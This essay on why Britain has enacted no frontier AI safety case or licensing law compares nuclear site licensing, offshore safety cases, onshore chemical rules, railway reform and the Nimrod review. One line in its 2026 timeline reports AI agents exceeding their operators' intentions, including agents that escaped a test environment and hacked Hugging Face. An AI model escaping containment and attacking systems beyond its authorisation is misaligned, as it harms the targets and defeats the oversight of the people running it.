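# Why Britain's safety case tradition produced no frontier AI licensing law

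## What Britain did not enact, and the terms needed to ask why

As of 6 December 2026, no United Kingdom statute in force requires the developer of a frontier AI model to get permission before releasing it, submit a safety case for it, or let the state test it first. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". A public body, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator, and developers give it access by agreement.

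The gap stands out because British law forbids a company to run a nuclear reactor, or an oil platform in British waters, until a regulator has licensed the site or accepted a written argument that the operation is safe. Ministers have also said they would legislate for AI. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) quotes the Labour Party's 2024 election promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and notes that the government has introduced no legislation on the subject since.

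Data protection, consumer and criminal law apply to AI developers as they do to other companies. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also gives ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough reports that ministers had not used this power by October 2026. Britain still lacks a duty that takes effect before a developer releases a model.

### Safety cases and the people who must make them

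A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose a farmer wants to let thirty schoolchildren cross a wooden footbridge on her land. Her claim is that the bridge will hold them on a dry day. Her evidence is that it held 2,400 kilograms of sandbags for an hour last week without sagging, and that a carpenter found no rot. Her reasoning is that thirty children weigh about 1,200 kilograms, half the test load, and that nothing has happened to the bridge since the test. Once she writes this down, she has a small safety case. Her claim could still be false even if her evidence is accurate, because children jump and she tested the bridge only with a still load. Her argument also doesn't cover a tractor, or the same children crossing after a flood.

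The vocabulary of claim, argument and evidence is standard in the nuclear industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety regulator, uses it in *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors. One sample claim in the guide is that reactor fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence for such a claim includes engineering calculations, test results and operating experience, and the argument is the explanation of why that evidence is enough. ONR doesn't prescribe a layout or notation, but it expects whoever writes a safety case to point out where it is optimistic, uncertain or weak.

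*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A safety case is about an outcome, so a developer that has tested a model with the best available techniques must still show from the results that the model is safe enough. The paper treats a system as unsafe until the argument convincingly shows otherwise. It also distinguishes a safety case, which covers one system, from the "safety frameworks" that AI companies publish, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. A company can follow its framework fully and still have to explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

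The duty holder is the person or company legally required to manage a risk and make the safety case. In the example this is the farmer, even if she pays an engineer to write the document. ONR likewise says that a manager inside the company may hold the title of safety case owner, but legal responsibility stays with the duty holder. The duty holder must usually reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. The farmer must fit a £200 handrail if it would prevent most falls, but she need not spend £200,000 on a concrete bridge to remove the small risk that remains.

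ALARP is part of goal-setting regulation, in which rules state the safety outcome and leave the operator to choose and justify the means. Prescriptive regulation instead specifies the means, such as the thickness of the planks and the height of the rail. TUV UK (2022), an engineering firm, says the nuclear industry prefers goal-setting because reactors, waste stores and fuel plants differ so much that detailed rules for each would take too long and cost too much to write. Goal-setting also explains why safety cases exist, since a regulator without a list of required means can judge an operator only by reading an account of why the chosen means are good enough. Buhl and colleagues expect the same flexibility to suit AI, where any fixed list of tests would soon be out of date.

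### Four duties that people run together

The terms "safety case laws" and "licensing" cover at least four separate duties, though newspapers and politicians often treat them as one thing. The duties are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the regulator never replies.

| Duty | What the company must do | What the regulator must do | If the regulator never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Make a safety case and keep it up to date | Nothing in advance; it may ask to see the case | The company may start |
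| Submission | Write the case and send it in | Receive it, and perhaps read and comment | The company may start, at most after a fixed wait |
| Acceptance | Write the case, send it in and wait | Decide whether the case meets the legal test | The company may not start |
| Licence | Apply for permission and obey its conditions | Grant or refuse, and later vary or withdraw | The company may not start |

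Only the last two rows describe a permissioning regime. The term comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates general workplaces and offshore safety. Under such a regime, according to HSE's *Permissioning and licensing*, particular work can start or continue only when the regulator consents, issues a licence or accepts a safety case. HSE applies the approach to work with significant hazard, risk or public concern, such as work that could cause multiple deaths from one event or a linked series of events, or widespread serious harm to health.

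Parliament could enact any of the four without the next, and British law already has examples at or near each level. Hospitals, factories and universities that work with radiation mostly manage the risk through written assessments, as ONR explains, and hold no nuclear site licence. Operators of the largest onshore chemical sites must go further and prepare a safety report for the authorities, but *Control of Major Accidents*, an online industry guide from Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation, states that "No consent is required". This example is imperfect because HSE describes these reports on the same page as its permissioning regimes, and the authorities can stop a site whose precautions are seriously deficient.

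Acceptance is the regulator's decision that a submitted safety case meets the legal test. Operating without it is an offence. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define a "current safety case" as one that HSE and the Secretary of State, acting jointly as the competent authority, have accepted. The definition also covers some later revisions that need only be recorded, not accepted again. Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* sets out the rule that a revision making a material change must be accepted before it takes effect.

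A licence is a formal permission, usually with conditions, that the regulator can refuse, vary or withdraw. It does not have to rest on a safety case. HSE licenses firms to remove asbestos and to make or store explosives, but the safety cases it describes come from offshore oil and gas. Nuclear law combines the two. The site licence is legally binding and has 36 conditions, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. One condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

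Applied to AI, the weakest of these laws would require a developer to write a safety case before release and keep it for an inspector to read later. Defenders of safety cases have always valued the writing itself. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wanted such regimes to "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks". A submission law would also let the state know what the safety case contains. Acceptance would add a veto, and a licence would add power over the developer that continues after release. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it and a decision-maker acts on it. That decision-maker can be the company's own board. A regulator can make the final decision against the company's wishes only if a statute gives it that power.

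A duty to allow testing differs from all four. In a state test, officials gather the evidence themselves and the developer need not argue anything, whereas in a safety case the developer supplies both the evidence and the reasoning. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in its list of ten gaps in British AI law, has separate entries for powers of access to models, safety evidence before release and the power to halt deployment.

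### From the white paper to December 2026

- March 2023: the government publishes a white paper with five principles for existing regulators to apply to AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts an AI safety summit that produces an agreement on testing models before release, which Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, describes. The AI Safety Institute begins work the same year.
- July 2024: Labour wins the general election and repeats its commitment on AI in the King's Speech, the government's programme for the parliamentary session.
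- February 2025: the government renames the Institute the AI Security Institute.
- 12 November 2025: ministers introduce a bill on the cyber security of essential services, the date of which appears in the House of Commons' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025).
- 2026: Parliament passes the Crime and Policing Act, with its power to make regulations on AI safety.
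- Summer 2026: AI agents go beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents. In one, agents running on an OpenAI model escape a test environment and hack the company Hugging Face.
- October 2026: the AI minister tells MPs that the Institute has kept its early access to models by working with the developers and the US government (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is the written statement). On 19 October the government tables an AI amendment to the cyber bill, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.
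- 18 November 2026: the MPs' committee publishes its ten gaps.
- 6 December 2026: the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejects a law requiring independent tests of advanced models in a BBC interview, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports.

### How to explain a law that nobody passed

Enacted laws leave a record of drafts, debates and votes, but the frontier AI bill never reached Parliament, so there are no votes on it to analyse. The reasons ministers have given for not legislating are evidence, but a reason given in December 2026 may not be the one that mattered in the autumn of 2024.

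The proposed causes of the missing AI law are easier to test by comparing AI with nuclear sites, offshore platforms and railways, for which Britain did legislate. If AI has no such law because it has had no disaster, then the older laws should have followed disasters, and a permissioning regime that came before any British accident would count against the explanation. If the obstacle is that the developers are foreign, Britain should also struggle to impose prior approval on other foreign products. Pesticides are a fair test, since they need approval before sale in Britain wherever the manufacturer is based.

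Any explanation must also fit the timing. The new government promised binding rules in July 2024, even though most of the leading developers were foreign and a model was as easy to copy then as now. Conditions like these, which were the same before and after the promise, may help explain why Britain had no law in 2023, but they cannot alone explain why ministers made the promise and then let it lapse. Something else must have changed, or ministers must have learned something.

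Separating the four duties also helps test an explanation, because one that accounts for the missing licence may not account for the missing duties to write or submit a safety case. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for AI safety cases were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. That is a fair reason not to require a regulator's acceptance of a case, since the regulator would have no settled standard for approving one, but it is a poor reason for having no duty to write or submit one.

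The method is limited because Britain has only a handful of permissioning regimes, and because several causes that were each too weak to block a law might have blocked it together. Official criteria such as HSE's also may not explain why Parliament acted in the past. Nuclear Engineering International reported on a consultation by the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, on a draft policy for permissioning regimes. Respondents to an earlier discussion paper, published in 2000, had asked for more clarity about the reasons for imposing these regimes, even though the nuclear licensing statute was by then 35 years old.

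The candidate explanations are these:

- Disaster: Britain passed its safety case laws after accidents that killed many people, and AI has had no comparable accident.
- Installation: the older laws attach to a plant, platform or site under British control, while an AI model is a file that people can copy and run anywhere.
- Method: nobody can yet write a safety case for a highly capable model that a regulator could confidently accept.
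- Regulation by use: the 2023 white paper left AI to the regulators of the sectors that use it, so no regulator had charge of the models themselves.
- Voluntary access: the Institute could test models by agreement, which made compulsion look unnecessary or even risky.
- Security: from 2025 the government treated frontier AI mainly as a matter of crime and national security, and so turned to cyber law instead of industrial safety law.
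- Jurisdiction and dependence: Britain relies on American and Chinese models, as Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, stresses, and Reynolds fears that a British law could cost the country access to the newest ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.
- Indecision: ministers could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address, the difficulty that Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October 2026.

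## Permission to operate in nuclear and offshore law

The installation and method explanations both depend on what the older laws require a company to get permission for, and how sure the regulator must be before granting it. Nuclear and offshore law differ on both points. ONR can license a company to use a site before the company has finished the safety case for its reactor, and it then controls the dangerous steps one at a time through licence conditions. The offshore regulator must accept a safety case for the whole installation before production starts.

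### The nuclear site licence

Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may use a site in Britain to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence for that site. The rule also covers other installations that ministers list in regulations, such as plants that make reactor fuel and stores for used fuel. Ministers can list only installations that produce or use atomic energy, support that work in a way that can emit radiation, or hold nuclear fuel or large amounts of the radioactive matter that comes from it. Anyone who breaks the rule in Great Britain can go to prison for up to two years. The Act consolidated earlier statutes, the first of which Parliament passed in 1959, two years after the Windscale reactor fire.

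Parliament requires nuclear site licences for particular machines in particular places. A reactor that forms part of a ship or submarine needs no site licence. The Energy Act 2023 changed which plants need one, and since September 2024 a fusion plant has not needed a licence, while a reactor in or under the territorial sea has. This gives some support to the installation explanation, since Parliament updated nuclear law by redefining plants and sites.

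Only a company or other corporate body can hold the licence, and it cannot transfer it, so a new operator must apply for its own. ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it can add, change or remove conditions later. It can also revoke the licence at any time. The company's duties continue after revocation, because ONR can still direct it to guard against radiation from anything left on the site.

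### From the application to the first chain reaction

ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains the licensing process to applicants. A company first builds an organisation capable of holding a licence, then applies with a dossier about its staff, its safety arrangements and the site. ONR assesses the dossier, consults the environmental regulator and asks the energy department about the company's finances. ONR's assessors write a report with a recommendation, and the Chief Nuclear Inspector decides whether to grant the licence.

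If the assessors find faults, the applicant gets a chance to correct them. A company that ONR turns down receives written reasons and can apply again, but it has no statutory right of appeal. The company can ask ONR to review how the decision was made, or seek judicial review of whether it was lawful. Applicants and licence holders pay ONR's costs.

An applicant can get the licence before it finishes the safety case for building the reactor, but it still cannot start the reactor at that point. At the licensing stage, ONR asks for a report showing that the site is suitable, and evidence that the company can manage nuclear safety and comply with the licence conditions. ONR sees an advantage in licensing early, because the company then develops its design and safety case under regulatory control.

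After granting the licence, ONR sets hold points, stages that the company cannot pass without ONR's permission. An early one usually comes before the company pours structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, because bad foundations could endanger a reactor years later. Others usually cover commissioning (the testing of the finished plant), the arrival of nuclear fuel, and first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each hold point the company typically submits a safety case for the next step, and ONR decides whether it is adequate.

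Hold points weaken one version of the method explanation, because a regulator can license a company before anyone can write the final safety case, provided it can hold the company at each stage until the argument for the next one is good enough. But ONR has decades of experience judging reactor safety cases, and a regulator of highly capable AI models would start with no comparable experience.

### The 36 conditions

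Most of the standard conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) require the company to make "adequate arrangements" for some part of its work, and few set a technical standard. The conditions also give ONR discretionary powers.

Condition 14 requires the company to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases in every phase, from design to decommissioning. ONR can demand copies of any of this documentation. It can also approve the arrangements themselves, after which the company cannot change them without ONR's approval. Under condition 15, the company must review its safety cases periodically, and ONR can order it to reassess a particular matter by a particular date.

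Condition 23 requires the company to have a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to use that case to identify the limits within which the operation has to stay. The company must obey these limits, called operating rules, at all times. If a safety case assumes that a coolant never exceeds a certain temperature, that temperature becomes a legal limit.

Licence condition 22 covers modifications. An operator that wants to replace the software controlling a reactor's cooling pumps, for example, must classify the change by its importance to safety, write a justification and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. If ONR specifies, the operator needs its consent before each stage. ONR can also order the operator to halt the work. The licence counts a change to the safety case as a modification, so the condition applies even when an operator rewrites only its argument.

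Several conditions regulate the company more than the plant. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the company's operation. The company must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, and must tell ONR why if it intends to reject the committee's advice. Condition 36 covers staffing and money, and ONR can use it to stop a reorganisation that might affect safety. These conditions weaken the installation explanation because much of what ONR supervises is how an organisation behaves, even though the licence belongs to a site. An AI developer is also an organisation with staff, committees and internal rules.

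ONR's strongest operational power is in condition 31, which lets ONR direct the company to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within a period ONR chooses. ONR doesn't have to take the company to court first, and the company cannot restart without ONR's consent.

Inspectors judge safety cases against ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The principles are mainly guidance, and ONR warns designers that they are not sufficient on their own as design or operational standards. A company therefore has to persuade specialist inspectors, who are free to disagree with it.

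### Offshore safety cases since 1992

Ministers made the first offshore safety case regulations in 1992, four years after the Piper Alpha disaster. The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced them in April 2006. On 19 July 2015, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* replaced the 2005 regulations in the territorial sea and on the continental shelf, partly to implement a European Union directive. The 2005 regulations still apply in internal waters such as estuaries, according to HSE's guide to the 2015 regulations.

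HSE had to build an offshore inspectorate while the law was taking shape. Barrell (1992) reported about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, with a target of about 400 by April 1994. HSE could not assess every installation at once, so it agreed with the industry on a list of 61 priority safety cases and planned to judge at least one from each North Sea operator as soon as possible, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994). Ministers evidently made the regulations before the regulator was fully staffed.

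The duty holder is the operator of a production platform, or the owner of a mobile drilling rig or other installation that does not produce oil or gas. In its safety case, the duty holder must show that its management system is adequate to comply with the law and control its contractors, and that it has arrangements for independent audit. It must also identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the likelihood and severity of each accident, and set out suitable measures to control the risk. A major accident includes a fire, explosion or loss of control of a well that could kill or seriously injure someone, and any other event at work that kills or seriously injures five or more people.

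The duty holder must also have an independent verifier examine the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident, and the parts meant to prevent one. The regulations expressly include computer programs among these parts. British safety law has therefore covered such software for years, but as part of an installation rather than as a product in its own right.

The timetable depends on the activity:

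- **Design of a new production platform:** the operator sends a design notification early enough to act on comments that the regulator makes within three months.
- **Start of production:** the operator sends the safety case at least six months before, and cannot start until the regulator accepts it.
- **Arrival of a mobile rig:** the owner sends the safety case at least three months before moving the rig in British waters to operate there, and again needs acceptance.
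- **Drilling a well:** the company responsible for the well sends a notification at least 21 days before. Some lighter work needs only ten days.
- **After acceptance:** the duty holder reviews the whole safety case at least every five years and sends the regulator a summary of the results.

One set of regulations gives the regulator a veto over a platform but requires only notice of individual jobs done from it. A company can start drilling when the 21-day notice period ends unless the regulator objects, whereas a platform operator must wait for approval.

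### What acceptance means

In *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance written for the earlier regulations, HSE tells its inspectors that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". It means that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case for health and safety. HSE reads the legal duty to "demonstrate" something as a duty to show it, not to prove it.

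HSE also does not verify the facts in the document as part of this decision, so it treats an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious breach. Inspectors should find a case deficient if the management system is unlikely to keep the duty holder within the law, if mistakes in identifying hazards undermine the decisions based on them, or if the duty holder could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

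What acceptance requires matters for the method explanation. If it meant certifying that nothing would go wrong, an acceptance law for AI would be impossible, because there is no way to prove a model safe. Offshore acceptance requires less, but the inspector still needs a standard for judging the argument. Established engineering practice and a large body of existing law provide one.

The duty holder must then follow the procedures in the accepted case. A material change needs fresh acceptance, so the duty holder must send the regulator a version of the case with the revisions clearly marked, normally at least three months in advance. Moving a production platform always counts as a material change, while drilling a well never does. HSE's *Material change to a safety case* explains that in less clear cases the duty holder decides first, but HSE can challenge the decision.

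The rule is stricter for operation than for construction. Under the 2005 regulations, according to HSE's guidance to inspectors, a company could begin work on a major modification before acceptance but could not legally operate the modified installation until acceptance. HSE aimed to finish its assessment within the three months but was not legally required to, so the company bore the cost of any delay.

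The regulator can also direct the duty holder to revise a case it has already accepted, giving reasons and at least 28 days to respond. If the revisions are not good enough, it can suspend the whole case, and the duty holder must stop operating the installation until the suspension ends. Separately, it can prohibit operation if it thinks the case's measures for preventing a major accident or limiting its consequences are insufficient.

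For oil and gas, the joint authority of HSE and the Secretary of State has used the name Offshore Major Accident Regulator since Brexit, according to HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance*. Ministers have also amended the 2015 regulations to cover offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production, where HSE decides alone. They did not need to design a new scheme because both industries use offshore installations.

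### Onshore chemical sites

Operators of the largest onshore chemical sites submit safety reports under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), but they do not need consent to operate. Much of a COMAH report resembles an offshore safety case, and the consequences of an accident can be as bad or worse because people may live next to the site.

HSE and the environmental regulator examine an onshore operator's report and give the operator their conclusions, but they can prohibit operation only if the site's precautions are seriously deficient. Offshore, HSE can decline to accept a safety case because one further precaution is reasonably practicable. Onshore sites don't need permission to operate, so an operator with the same shortcoming might face enforcement action over that precaution but would not lose the right to operate.

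COMAH is therefore a working British precedent for an AI law that requires submission without acceptance.

### How much safety is enough

An offshore safety case is deficient if further precautions are reasonably practicable, and nuclear operators must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The leading decision on the phrase "reasonably practicable" is the Court of Appeal's 1949 ruling in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which concerned whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

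Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales on which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice of money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The burden of proof is on the owner, who can refuse the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

Lawyers often write "so far as is reasonably practicable" where engineers write ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says the two terms are interchangeable except in formal legal documents. Most decisions need no elaborate calculations, because regulators first check whether the company follows the law, official codes and recognised good practice. A cost-benefit analysis can help with harder choices, according to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*.

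HSE also uses rough numerical limits, which it published in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year is normally intolerable for a worker, whatever the cost of reducing it. For a member of the public the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. ALARP matters mainly for risks between these levels.

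Suppose 100 people work on a platform and each has a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. A new fire protection system would cost £1 million and halve that risk for the platform's remaining 20 years. The risk is below the limit for workers but far above the broadly acceptable level, so the operator has to consider installing the system.

- Expected deaths without the system: 100 × 2/10,000 × 20 = 0.4
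- Expected deaths with the system: 100 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.2
- Expected deaths prevented: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2
- Cost for each death prevented: £1 million ÷ 0.2 = £5 million

The operator now needs a value for preventing a death, meaning the amount worth spending to remove small risks from many people, not the price of a particular person's life. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives official averages for workplace deaths, injuries and illness, counting both human and financial costs. Suppose the value is £2 million, a round number used for easy arithmetic rather than HSE's own figure. Preventing 0.2 deaths is then worth £400,000, and the system costs 2.5 times that.

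An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system, but the *Edwards* test probably would not. The court set no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, and HSE has no fixed formula. HSE suggested in its evidence to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs of up to about three times the benefits could be justified for risks to workers. By that standard the operator should install the system. Discounting the future benefits at 1.5% a year would raise the ratio to about 2.9, just under three.

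The answer also depends on facts unrelated to how dangerous the platform is today. If the platform will close in five years, the system prevents only 0.05 deaths, so the benefit falls to £100,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit rises to 10. The operator could then make a good argument for refusing. If the system would also save £300,000 in repairs, the operator must subtract that from the cost, because HSE counts costs net of the operator's savings (*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*).

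All of this depends on the estimate of 2 in 10,000, which the operator has to justify. An operator that underestimates the risk by a factor of ten will undervalue the precaution by the same factor.

### Inspection and punishment

ONR and HSE rarely begin with the heaviest penalty. ONR (2019) tells its inspectors to assess the risk, compare it with a benchmark standard and work out a baseline level of enforcement. They then adjust that level for the duty holder's circumstances and wider strategic factors, and record their reasons. When an offshore installation operates without an accepted safety case, HSE's starting point is an improvement notice, which is an order to correct a breach by a set date. HSE's guidance also instructs inspectors to consider prosecution. Sending in a late or incomplete safety case is not in itself an offence.

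Inspectors under both schemes can enter sites, investigate, demand documents and issue notices that stop dangerous work. HSE's inspectors get these powers from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and ONR's from the Energy Act 2013. When someone with duties on a nuclear site breaks a licence condition, both that person and the licensee commit an offence.

| | Nuclear sites | Offshore oil and gas | Largest onshore chemical sites |
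|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Release of radiation | Fire, explosion, loss of well control, structural failure | Fire, explosion, release of dangerous substances |
| Duty holder | The licensed company | The platform's operator or the mobile rig's owner | The site's operator |
| What is permitted | Use of a named site, then each step at which ONR sets a hold point | Operation of an installation under its accepted safety case | No permission; the operator submits a safety report |
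| Who decides | ONR | HSE and the Secretary of State, jointly | HSE and the environmental regulator examine the report and can prohibit operation |
| Inspection and control powers | Enter, investigate, demand documents and tests, halt modifications, shut down plant | Enter, investigate, call in the safety case, order revisions, suspend the case, prohibit operation | Enter, investigate, demand information, issue notices, prohibit operation |
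| Maximum penalty in Great Britain | Two years in prison and a fine, for operating without a licence or breaking a condition | Two years in prison and a fine, for operating without an accepted case | Two years in prison and a fine, for breaking the regulations |

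## Where Britain dropped, criticised and extended safety cases

Safety case law spread unevenly across dangerous industries, so there was no established pattern for extending it to AI. In April 2006 ministers brought in new safety case regulations for offshore platforms and began to phase out those for railways. An independent review later attacked the way the armed forces wrote safety cases, and a government taskforce said that nuclear regulation had become too cautious. Parliament nevertheless created new schemes for tall residential buildings and self-driving vehicles.

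### The railways, 1994 to 2006

Ministers introduced railway safety cases while they were breaking up British Rail, the state company that had run both the track and the trains. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, the company in control of the track could not let trains run on it until HSE had accepted its safety case. Each train operator also needed an accepted safety case, but normally sent it to the track company instead of HSE. The track company checked whether the operator's procedures would allow it to meet its own safety duties.

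If the track company turned down an operator's safety case, the operator could take it to the Secretary of State within 28 days. One private company could therefore keep another off the railway unless a minister disagreed. Ministers replaced these regulations in 2000 but kept the safety case.

Britain dropped safety cases for railways in 2006. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that a company on the main line must instead have a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which it controls its risks. Train operators need a safety certificate to run trains on the main line, and track companies need a safety authorisation. The regulator issues either one only after accepting the company's system.

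The impact assessment published with the memorandum described the old and new schemes as "broadly comparable in intention and effect". In some ways the new one is stricter. HSE accepted each railway safety case once and had no power to revoke its acceptance, whereas a certificate lasts at most five years and the regulator can revoke it. But since 2006 operators have only had to notify the regulator of material changes to their arrangements, where they used to need HSE's agreement before making them.

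The government gave several reasons for the change. A 2004 European Union directive required a common system of certificates, part of which a train company could use in other member states. Ministers also wanted less paperwork. They hoped to free perhaps a quarter of companies, mostly maintenance contractors, from needing permission, and to move inspectors from reading safety cases to checking the railway itself. The Health and Safety Commission believed a regulator should give direct approval only in the areas of highest risk, which in its view did not include new trains and equipment.

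Rail safety regulation moved from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), on 1 April 2006. The government had decided in a review that one body should oversee the railways' safety, performance and cost. That decision was about who should regulate, so it is not evidence against safety cases.

Some of the companies affected preferred the old rules. Network Rail, which runs the track, wanted train operators to remain bound by its safety case. The department replied that the directive treated all the companies as equals who must cooperate. Heritage railways had been getting official approval of new equipment mostly free of charge, and they objected that they would now have to find or hire a competent person to check it instead. The minister let them and the tramways use the old procedure until 2008.

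A defender of safety cases can fairly reply that ministers changed the document railway operators had to submit but kept the requirement to get permission. The Department for Transport's *Second post implementation review of the ROGS* lists the end of railway safety cases among "significant deregulatory changes", yet main line operators still need the regulator's acceptance before they can start. Even ministers who disliked safety cases could have chosen the equivalent for AI, a law under which a regulator accepts a developer's company-wide safety framework instead of a separate argument for each model.

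### What went wrong with the Nimrod

In September 2006 an RAF surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review. In his October 2009 report, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

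He found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that consultants charged more than £3 million for one document, Nimrod Safety Case 2. The money and staff time might instead have gone into managing the aircraft's safety.

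This criticism applies even to carefully drafted safety cases, because a person whose job is to argue that something is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once they have enough. Buhl and colleagues' rule that an AI system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise would guard against this, but only if the writers believe the system could turn out to be unsafe.

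Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod never had a proper one. According to Human Factors 101, a suitable assessment would have identified the risks from modifications to the aircraft, including the one that let it refuel in the air. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that the armed forces had used safety cases only since 2002, and that industries with longer experience had also struggled with them. The reply is plausible for the Nimrod but weaker as a general defence, because if defenders blame every accident on a bad safety case, no accident can count against the method.

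Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them short, proportionate and easy to understand, with each organisation writing its own. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's response and said it had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The accepted recommendations included a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

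The ministry drew up the Nimrod safety case before the new authority existed, so no independent airworthiness regulator could reject it. The failure therefore suggests that an AI law requiring safety cases without outside review could produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. It is weaker evidence against a law that also requires a regulator to accept each safety case.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

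It is hard to show that safety cases reduce accidents. Railway safety in Britain improved after 1994, but that was also the year of privatisation, so we can't tell from the trend alone which change helped. The regulations also covered the whole national railway, so there was no similar group of British operators without safety cases for comparison.

Major accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a law works. Suppose a railway averages five a decade, each independent of the others. Even if a new law does nothing, there is about a one in eight chance of two or fewer in the next decade, which could make the law look successful. If the law instead halves the risk, there is still about a one in nine chance of five or more, which could make it look useless.

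HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations* covered the periods before and after 1994. The 2006 impact assessment used that evaluation as a source and considered seven options for changing the law. It put the cost of deaths and injuries on the railways at about £1.32 billion over ten years but could not estimate how much of this any option would save, so ministers had no figure for the safety benefit of moving inspectors from paperwork to the track.

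Defenders can answer that missing evidence of a benefit is not evidence that there is none. They can also measure warning signs that occur more often than disasters, such as broken rails and trains passing red signals. Or they can survey people who work under the rules, as the Office of Rail and Road did in its three-year evaluation of the 2006 regulations. These methods can show whether companies behave differently, though not how many major accidents the change prevents.

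An AI safety case law would have the same problem, with fewer past accidents to study. That is a reasonable ground for doubting its benefits, but Parliament extended safety cases to housing in 2022 despite similar uncertainty.

### The complaint that nuclear regulation is disproportionate

The Nimrod safety case was careless, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained of excessive caution in the nuclear industry. John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led the taskforce, which the prime minister set up in 2025. It published 47 recommendations in November 2025 and found a "systemic failure" involving regulators, government and the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*. The taskforce blamed fragmented regulation for costly decisions that were out of proportion to the risk.

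Some of this caution comes from the law, because the *Edwards* test makes companies pay for some precautions that cost more than their benefit. If the company and its regulator also estimate the risk cautiously, the two margins of caution multiply. An operator that assumes twice the true risk and spends up to three times the apparent benefit could spend six times the real benefit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not each regulator, decide how much risk is tolerable, and that the safety case once again be a document for the duty holder's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". This resembles Haddon-Cave's complaint about paperwork, although he blamed complacency and the taskforce blamed an overly conservative culture.

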